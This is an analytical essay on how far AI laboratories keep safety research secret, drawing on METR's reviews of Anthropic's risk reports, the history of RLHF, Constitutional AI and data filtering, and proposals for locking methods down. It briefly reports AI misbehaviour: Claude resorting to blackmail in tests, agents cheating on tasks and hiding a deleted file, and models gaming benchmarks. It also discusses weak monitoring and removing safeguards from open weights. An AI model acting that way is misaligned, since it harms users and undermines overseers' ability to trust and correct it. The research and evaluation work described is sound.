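Researchers can estimate how long a capability method stays secret because rivals eventually release models that match its results. Unpublished safety research usually provides no such evidence, so outsiders have to rely on what a laboratory publishes, what its staff tell them, and what the few evaluators it allows inside report. These sources suggest that the largest laboratories publish a good deal of safety research but withhold an amount unknown to outsiders, partly to protect their business and reputation.

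### What the public documents cover

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, using a flagship model from each, such as OpenAI's o3. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index team prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team also made several indicators stricter that year to ensure that disclosures were useful. This is another reason not to read the fall in the average score simply as growing secrecy.

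An index like this is better at detecting secrecy about training data than about safety research. Every model has training data, so the team can tell when a company has not described it, but they cannot tell when a company has left a useful safety technique unpublished.

Secrecy about training also makes published safety results harder to interpret. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR points out that it is hard to tell whether training only taught a model to game these tests (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

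Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviews 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on having companies disclose information privately. This may tell regulators and chosen auditors more without giving independent researchers any new information.

Some public documents are very detailed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. The report is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on its security content. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous material. A company that cared only about its image would probably have left that out.

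Anthropic removed other findings entirely. It had its model, Claude, review the risk assessment, and Claude objected to the complete redaction of an incident it judged among the most informative about alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

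### What staff say about the rules

The main evidence about research that laboratories never make public is what their employees say. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, collects accounts from current and former staff. Its author questioned them and looked for the laboratories' publication policies. The author is confident that laboratories keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why.

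Accounts from OpenAI differ on how much of its safety work gets published. Calvin French-Owen, describing the company in July 2025, wrote that most of this work "isn't published" and that OpenAI should do more to get it out. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, does get published. Both could be right, because French-Owen saw mostly practical work on problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, much of which may go into products without anyone writing a paper.

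Gao also warned that other employees might feel more pressure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said that getting approval to publish had become harder over the years, especially for work that described a problem without a solution. But another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

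In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals.

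The article does not establish how many safety papers the embargo delays, since a paper can be strategic without being about safety. But six months is a long delay for a safety technique, because open-weight models can catch up with closed ones in that time. By the time a paper appears, other developers may have released models that could have used the technique.

Anthropic's staff described a more permissive policy. In late 2023 a prominent employee told the post's author that Anthropic published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. A lead researcher later said that colleagues were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. It seemed to the author that Anthropic decided case by case, with a preference for publishing.

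There are only a few of these accounts, two of them from Anthropic, and the people who gave them are not a random sample. Former employees with a complaint may be more eager to talk, and current employees have reasons to defend their employer. The rules may also have changed since 2025.

Counting published safety papers would not show how much laboratories withhold, just as counting patents does not show how much inventors kept secret. Moser used the catalogues of world's fairs to find inventions that were never patented, but no public catalogue lists laboratories' unpublished findings.

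### Reasons for holding research back

Some safety work goes unpublished because writing a good paper takes time, and laboratories value work that improves the next model. The lead researcher at Anthropic described weighing the time needed to write papers. Much safety engineering also builds on published methods, so the people who do it may not think it is worth writing up. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that such reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work. If so, outsiders are mostly missing small improvements, though these could add up.

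Adler and the former policy researcher also said that reputation mattered at OpenAI, and the former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times the same about their laboratory. Publishing an unflattering result can harm a laboratory's reputation. One reader of the post recalled that news articles vilified Claude after Anthropic reported that the model had resorted to blackmail in tests. Another reader thought Anthropic was partly to blame because it seemed to present some of Claude's drastic behaviour as a feature, although its own report called such behaviour concerning.

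The evidence that laboratories withhold work to stay ahead of competitors is strong for AI research in general but thinner for safety techniques. DeepMind's embargo seems to be partly about rivals. A laboratory could also gain from keeping a safety technique to itself, since a model that does not cheat on its tasks is a better product. But no informant described a particular technique that a laboratory had withheld for this reason.

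One reader doubted that competition would affect work on the most serious risks. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, so a customer gains almost nothing by choosing the supplier least likely to cause one. The reader compared this to a company's greenhouse gas emissions, which mostly harm other people. By this argument, laboratories would have a commercial reason to hide work on everyday reliability, but not work on catastrophic risk. The post's author replied that the two overlap. For example, a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs its owner money, and may also be a sign of much greater danger.

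The author suggests two further commercial motives but gives no evidence that either has influenced a laboratory. A company might withhold safety techniques until stricter laws make them valuable. It might also hide a technique that is too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company's own models lack it.

Dual use is a better reason for secrecy, at least in principle. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, started as a safety technique but also helped turn language models into profitable chatbots. Another reader of the post argued that a large share of laboratories' safety research is now on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI on work that people struggle to check. Such research also helps make models more capable, so laboratories probably do not want to publish it by default.

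Outsiders cannot easily verify this motive. A laboratory that withholds a dual-use method can still use it to improve its own models, so it would behave the same way whether it was protecting the public or its profits.

The last reason is that published research can contaminate later training data. AI models learn from text on the internet, which includes research about how AI misbehaves. The researcher Alex Turner uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that a model trained on claims that AIs behave badly becomes more likely to behave badly itself. Turner suggests filtering such text out of the training data, and does not think that pessimists about AI should stop sharing their views. Their silence would make little difference, since the data contains trillions of other words and word fragments.

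The argument is more convincing for details that a model could use against its developer. The clearest example of a laboratory acting on this concern is Anthropic, which, according to ai.rud.is, left weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public risk report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Filtering its own training data would not have been enough, because a human attacker or a model that can search the web could still have found the weaknesses.

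### Safety as a competitive edge in self-driving cars

The self-driving-car industry offers better evidence that companies can treat safety knowledge as a commercial asset. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes at length an interview study, published by Sandhaus and colleagues in April 2025, on why self-driving-car companies rarely share crash data. Interviewees saw safety knowledge as private knowledge that gave their company an edge, rather than as public knowledge. One called the data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution from it would be the first to reach the market.

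Interviewees said that sharing the data could also reveal important features of a company's models, because the way it collects, stores and labels its recordings can give them away. AI laboratories have a similar problem when evidence about a model's risks also reveals something about its training. The secrecy also leads to duplicated work. One interviewee complained that self-driving cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting "the same data over and over".

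The comparison with AI is imperfect because a company must show that its driverless cars are safe before putting them on the road, while AI companies have released chatbots without having to provide similar proof. Safety knowledge is therefore worth more to a car company. If governments start to require proof of safety from AI laboratories, some techniques that laboratories now have little commercial reason to hide could become valuable secrets.

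Crash data also differs from a safety technique because it is expensive to collect and its owner can keep learning from it. A laboratory's closest equivalent is probably its records of how people misuse its models and how the models misbehave.

### What laboratories tell each other

Laboratories could share safety research with one another without publishing it. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities of concern. The full agreement is not public, and *On closed-door AI safety research* found no sign that it covers safety techniques. If it does not, a laboratory could warn the others of a dangerous new capability without telling them how it kept its own model under control.

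Cotra writes that companies have tried to exchange evidence privately and found it very difficult, for legal and social reasons. Researchers at competing laboratories therefore learn about each other's safety work mainly from public papers and risk reports, which seldom contain enough detail to repeat the work.

Researchers also talk to each other, and the former OpenAI employee who described the Superalignment team said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The post's author doubts that they reach laboratories in China this way. If so, secrecy about safety techniques most hinders the companies that release many of the best open-weight models.

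### What METR could ask

A laboratory can also let outsiders examine its safety work and report what they find. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and relied on a questionnaire. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes how the questionnaire limited what METR could learn.

METR had to decide in advance what argument about risk it wanted to make, then write questions that were clearly relevant to that argument. For example, it could ask whether any model had a design that let it think in "neuralese", internal signals that people cannot read, instead of English. All four companies said they did not use such designs. But METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it could check for dangers it already had in mind but had little chance of discovering one that nobody had thought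 of.

Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers, and each company could redact anything from the report. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the information. Outside experts raised many considerations the group had missed once it could talk to a wider range of them, so secrecy had also delayed criticism of METR's own reasoning.

### What private evidence changed

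METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports with access to nonpublic material. Three of its reviews in 2026 found that the evidence was less reassuring than Anthropic had publicly suggested.

The first concerned the February report's argument about the risk of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) judged that this section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. Outside review can therefore improve what a company tells the public, even if the public never sees all the evidence.

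The second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out in October and relied only on the internal version of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to hide weaknesses that an attacker or a model could exploit, but the omissions also made its safeguards look better.

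The third review, in November, looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early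 warning threshold.

### More access, more redactions

For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions, though they had seen only one document. The same month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get access similar to employees'. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

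For its next assessment, METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With this access, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

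METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not properly check the assessment. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, which measure how much the company's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic withheld this information on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

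A rule that laboratories should publish risk findings and keep capability methods secret would not have settled this case, because the risk was that AI research might speed up too much, and evidence of that risk was also evidence about capability. Companies differ on how much of this evidence they can safely reveal. OpenAI published some of its pretraining metrics in the same month.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Outsiders would have learned something from that check about the scale of Anthropic's safety research, including the part it does not publish.

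Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that they should not trust METR, because it has too few staff, shares a building with some laboratory employees, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. However, its reviews contradicted or qualified Anthropic's public account, and METR revealed how much Anthropic had removed.

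In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic seeking the redacted evidence. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full assessment, saying that the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Both reasons favour secrecy in this case, so we cannot tell from the refusal how much weight Anthropic gives to safety and how much to its lead over rivals.

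## What became of safety techniques that were published

Three safety techniques published in detailed papers have spread widely among developers: reinforcement learning from human feedback, Constitutional AI, and the removal of dangerous material from training data. Developers often adopted the first two because they also make models more useful or cheaper to train. It is less clear how much publication mattered, since other researchers were already close to all three ideas.

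### Learning from human comparisons

In June 2017 Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which aimed to train AI on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. In one experiment, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

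With a language model, people compare two answers to the same question. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, it predicts 88%. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the original model makes it harder for the language model to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

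OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, in January 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported a mixed effect on safety. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful but more when told to be toxic, and it was no less biased.

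The method behind InstructGPT was dual-use, with a larger effect on usefulness than on safety. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Tuning the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Scores fell on some tests of reading and translation, but mixing ordinary training text into the process recovered most of the loss.

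Anthropic published its own version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in April 2022. DeepMind used human feedback for its chatbot Sparrow that September, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2 with a long account of how it had tuned the model on more than a million human comparisons. Meta probably relied on published papers more than the other three companies did. DeepMind's researchers had helped write the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", and two of their co-authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later co-founded Anthropic.

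Publication also let outsiders improve the technique. In May 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford described direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Meta used it for Llama 3 a year later, partly because it needed less computing power. The wartime secrecy orders suppressed this kind of follow-on innovation, though in this case it made commercial chatbots cheaper as well as making safety training easier.

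### Did publishing it speed up commercial AI?

Some AI safety researchers think reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did more harm than good because it turned language models into products and so drew money into the AI race. Christiano answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared.

Christiano had worked on training AI with human feedback because he expected the technique to fail eventually. People cannot reliably judge the work of an AI that is much more capable than they are, and an AI could behave well until it had a chance to do serious damage. He wanted researchers to work on those problems, but before 2017 most of those he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. Showing that the basic version worked made it possible to study the harder cases. He did not claim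 that all later work on human feedback was good for safety.

On the commercial charge, he argued that human feedback had not yet mattered much to revenue, because a company could get nearly as far by training a model to imitate good answers written by people. He expected the technique to matter more over time, but thought that by then other developers would have had plenty of reason to invent it. He also thought that withholding the technique would have led people to underestimate what language models could do, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later.

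Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment, and thought that imitation would have been a much worse way to build it. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a chatbot that anyone could easily try, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

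OpenAI was already selling a model tuned by imitation in 2022, which supports Christiano's argument. But Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of models trained with human feedback to those of models trained only by imitation, so human feedback had some commercial value. Because nobody released a version of ChatGPT trained without it, we cannot tell how much of the boom it caused.

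The timing suggests that publishing reinforcement learning from human feedback did not by itself set off the chatbot boom. Any laboratory could read about the method in 2017, and OpenAI showed in 2019 and 2020 that it worked on language models. Rivals hurried to build competing products only after seeing the success of ChatGPT, which came out more than five years after the first paper. GPT-3's published method also spread slowly.

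Christiano was probably right that others would have found the technique. Academics had been training software on people's comparisons since about 2011, though on much smaller problems. But this argument also weakens the case for publishing. If another laboratory would have published the same method in 2019, the 2017 paper brought the method's commercial effects and its benefits for safety research forward by only two years.

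### Written principles in place of human labels

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and people have to read harmful answers to judge them. In December 2022 Anthropic published a method that avoids most of these judgements. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model a short list of written principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer, and had it apply them in two stages.

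In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers and judges which better fits a principle. These judgements are used to train a reward model, which plays the same role as in ordinary training from human feedback. People still compare answers for helpfulness, but not for harmlessness.

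Bai and colleagues found that the resulting model was less harmful than one trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and no less helpful. It was also less evasive, explaining why it objected to a request instead of just declining. But when they trained it for too long, it became preachy and added stock phrases to its answers.

Other developers soon tested the idea. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared training on AI judgements with training on human ones. Raters found that 88% of answers from the model trained on AI judgements were harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human judgements and 64% for a model trained on neither. The two kinds of training worked about equally well for summarising. The researchers estimated that an AI judgement cost less than a tenth as much as a human one.

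The technique seems to work less well on small models. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied it to the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3. The share of attacks that got a harmful answer fell by 40.8%, but the helpfulness score also fell by 9.8%, and the model began to repeat itself. An independent researcher could test this only because Anthropic's method and Meta's weights were public.

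DeepSeek is the clearest case of a rival adopting a published safety technique. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, it credited Bai and colleagues for a method that Anthropic had published to make models harmless. DeepSeek used the method to make a better general assistant and did not present it as a safety measure. It used the model's own judgements as a source of reward on open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer, and said that this greatly improved the model's scores on such tasks.

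Other laboratories would probably have developed something like Anthropic's Constitutional AI on their own within a year or two. By June 2022 OpenAI had trained models to criticise their own summaries. DeepMind had given its chatbot Sparrow 23 written rules, though it relied on people to judge when Sparrow broke them. Anthropic's contribution was mostly to combine these approaches and provide evidence that a model's own judgements were good enough to train on.

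### Removing dangerous material from training data

Anyone who holds a model's weights can undo both techniques. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) stripped the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Researchers have therefore tried removing dangerous material from the training data, because an attacker has less to uncover in a model that never learned how to make a weapon.

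*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. A list of key terms flagged suspicious documents, and a small AI model then checked them. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about biological threats, and no worse than unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on up to 300 million words and word fragments of the missing material. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers added safeguards after they were trained. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for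 example through a search tool.

Anthropic's experiment, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), had a smaller effect. Removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data lowered the model's accuracy on a test of such knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model lost about a third of its accuracy above chance. The filtering did not measurably harm its mathematics, coding or prose.

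Both groups published in August 2025. That month, OpenAI said it had filtered material on biological threats out of the data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, using filters it had built for GPT-4o the year before. The idea was obvious and already in use, but the two groups' experiments were useful because they measured how well it works. O'Brien and colleagues also released their models so that others could attack them.

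### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied the approach to hacking. Refusals had not been enough with its earlier model, Kimi K3. According to NIST, the US standards agency, government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network.

While training the next model, Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed that material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

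Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to make the program run code of its choice. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

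| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. According to ChinaTechNews in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The cuts made a difference by that standard, because without them K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open-weight model on this test.

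The effect was smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, likely for two reasons. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data, whereas K3.1 Pro is, by Moonshot AI's account, a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Hacking is also closer to ordinary programming than weapons biology is to the rest of biology, and a model that understands source code well can often work out how to break it.

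That overlap could also help someone put the ability back. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), researchers made BERT, a small language model, lose most of its ability to recognise one category of input. It relearned the category in about 252 training steps, while an untrained model needed more than 1,000. An ordinary BERT that had never learned the category needed only 75, because its general knowledge was enough to pick up the missing skill quickly. This result may not carry over to K3.1 Pro, since recognising a category is much easier than writing an exploit, and *Deep Ignorance* found far more resistance for facts about biology.

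The cuts do not seem to have reduced the model's general ability much. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But the reported comparison between versions with and without the cuts covers only hacking, so the exact effect on general ability is unknown.

In describing the announcement, Maier goes through the data removal in detail and mentions no credit to earlier research. That is weak evidence about where the idea came from, because the announcement was a launch post and companies usually save citations for technical reports. Moonshot may have read the 2025 papers, but once it had traced the hacking ability to particular data, removing that data was the natural next step. It had another reason to act, because a week earlier China had proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or look for software flaws.

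### Gray Swan's cheating rates

If published techniques spread this easily, differences in safety between developers might come from the techniques they don't publish. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Readers can use it to see how developers differ, but not why. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. For example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

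| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) ranks agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in the first seven places. Small differences in the ranking mean little, since the true cheating rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

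Withheld know-how is one possible explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic may have found ways to discourage cheating that the others lack, and the open-weight developers, who depend more on published research, did worse than the leaders. But Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, nearly as wide as the range in the whole table, and secrecy between companies doesn't explain a gap within one company. Google may have learned something new between the two models, or it may have put less work into Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from its cheaper line.

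Unequal effort could explain a good deal, because some remedies for cheating are simple and public. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and found that strict written instructions alone cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the instructions made cheating more common in four models, so a developer cannot rely on them.

Companies may also prioritize different problems. Google's newest models were among the best in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A company with limited time might work on prompt injection before cheating, or the other way round.

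The tracker records what models do but not how developers trained them, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The data could become more informative if a company with a low rate published how it achieved that rate. If rivals then adopted the method and their rates fell, the size of the fall would roughly measure the harm the secrecy had done.

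## Expert proposals, from locked-down methods to full research transparency

Many people who have worked in AI laboratories or studied them have proposed rules for what laboratories should disclose. Their proposals mostly rest on forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built yet, so they are weaker evidence than records of how past inventions and AI methods spread. But they work out what a policy would involve in practice, and the date given in at least one of the forecasts has now arrived.

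### The case for locking methods down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that American laboratories had two things worth stealing, their model weights and their "algorithmic secrets", meaning unpublished training methods. He expected weights to matter most in a few years, when models would be far more capable, but he wanted methods protected immediately because the laboratories were already developing the ones that would produce those models.

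He estimated that better methods made training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a rival who stole two to four years of advances would gain as much as from a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He also estimated that US export controls on chips had perhaps tripled Chinese laboratories' computing costs. On these figures, one year of leaked methods would cancel the effect of the controls.

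Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of one or two years would give American developers a reasonable margin to make very powerful AI safe, but with a lead of one or two months they would have to race. The 2013 race model supports this, since a leader in that model can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is, though it must still choose to use its lead that way.

He thought laboratories could keep these secrets even though someone could pass on many of them in a short conversation. Quantitative trading firms guard similar secrets, and perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough. He accepted that strict security might slow research by 10%, and that no company would want to slow down alone. He therefore expected that only the government could provide the strongest protection, with vetted staff working under constant monitoring in secure facilities.

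He also forecast that, without better security, the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, whereas laboratories that kept their secrets could be years ahead. The 24 months ended in June 2026. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay published after that date, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and leaves open whether it will grow. He expected a lead that short if secrets leaked, but it could also have arisen without theft. DeepSeek developed R1 by combining published research with its own experiments, and nobody has shown that it stole anything. If rivals can often catch up this way, even perfect security would not have produced a lead of years.

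*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar case for security. It describes insider threats as a big problem, because a large fraction of researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and China's government is known to pressure people through their families and finances. But vetting strict enough to deal with this would probably exclude many innocent researchers, including some who work on safety.

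### What it takes to keep a method secret

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines what protecting a method would require. The report, written for RAND, an American research organisation, draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts and identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain a method. It takes no position on which methods laboratories should keep secret.

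A laboratory can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods also exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on them. Even a valuable method, such as the central idea of the transformer, can be compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The experts rated spying through people and careless talk by employees as highly feasible routes for every kind of attacker. The main defence is therefore to divide the research into compartments, so that few people know a complete method.

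| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted devices, sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Shielded rooms, travel restrictions, review of publications and social media |
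| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated sites, cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Most companies could reach the second level quickly. The experts disagreed about the higher levels, mostly about whether the protection was worth the price. People from the intelligence world tended to consider shielded and soundproofed rooms essential against hostile states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money. Some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks, so they may lose their value before a laboratory can build the facilities to protect them.

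The higher levels would also make safety work inside the laboratory harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which the top level forbids for the most sensitive compartments. Someone investigating why a finished model misbehaves may need to know about its data, pretraining and later training, the kind of combined access the compartments are meant to prevent.

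### Could a government classify AI research?

Aschenbrenner's measures would bind people who work for a laboratory, but a government could go further and forbid anyone to publish certain research. Mark and Scher examine how the United States might do this on the model of the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies sensitive nuclear research. Agencies would gain the power to classify kinds of AI research, including work by private researchers, and anyone who published it would face penalties like those for revealing other classified information.

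The main obstacle to forbidding researchers to publish is the First Amendment. Such a ban would be a "classic prior restraint", which stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be hard for a training method, because the harm would come only after someone had used the method to build a model and then misused the model or lost control of it. Academic research would probably get stronger protection than commercial research.

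Cryptography provides a precedent. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption algorithm, but US arms-export rules required a licence. A district court agreed that the software was a form of speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. That would make it easier to restrict the release of weights than the publication of methods, and they expect courts to allow a licensing system for releasing models.

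Some people want to restrict research in order to slow AI down. In online discussion of the AI Futures Project's recent proposals, one critic argued that most technical progress comes from people giving their insights away, as Google did with the transformer, and called for penalties on researchers who share new knowledge with one another. The wartime secrecy orders suggest that such a rule would reduce follow-on work. It would also reduce work on safety techniques unless the law could separate them from capability methods, which is impossible for dual-use methods.

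### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

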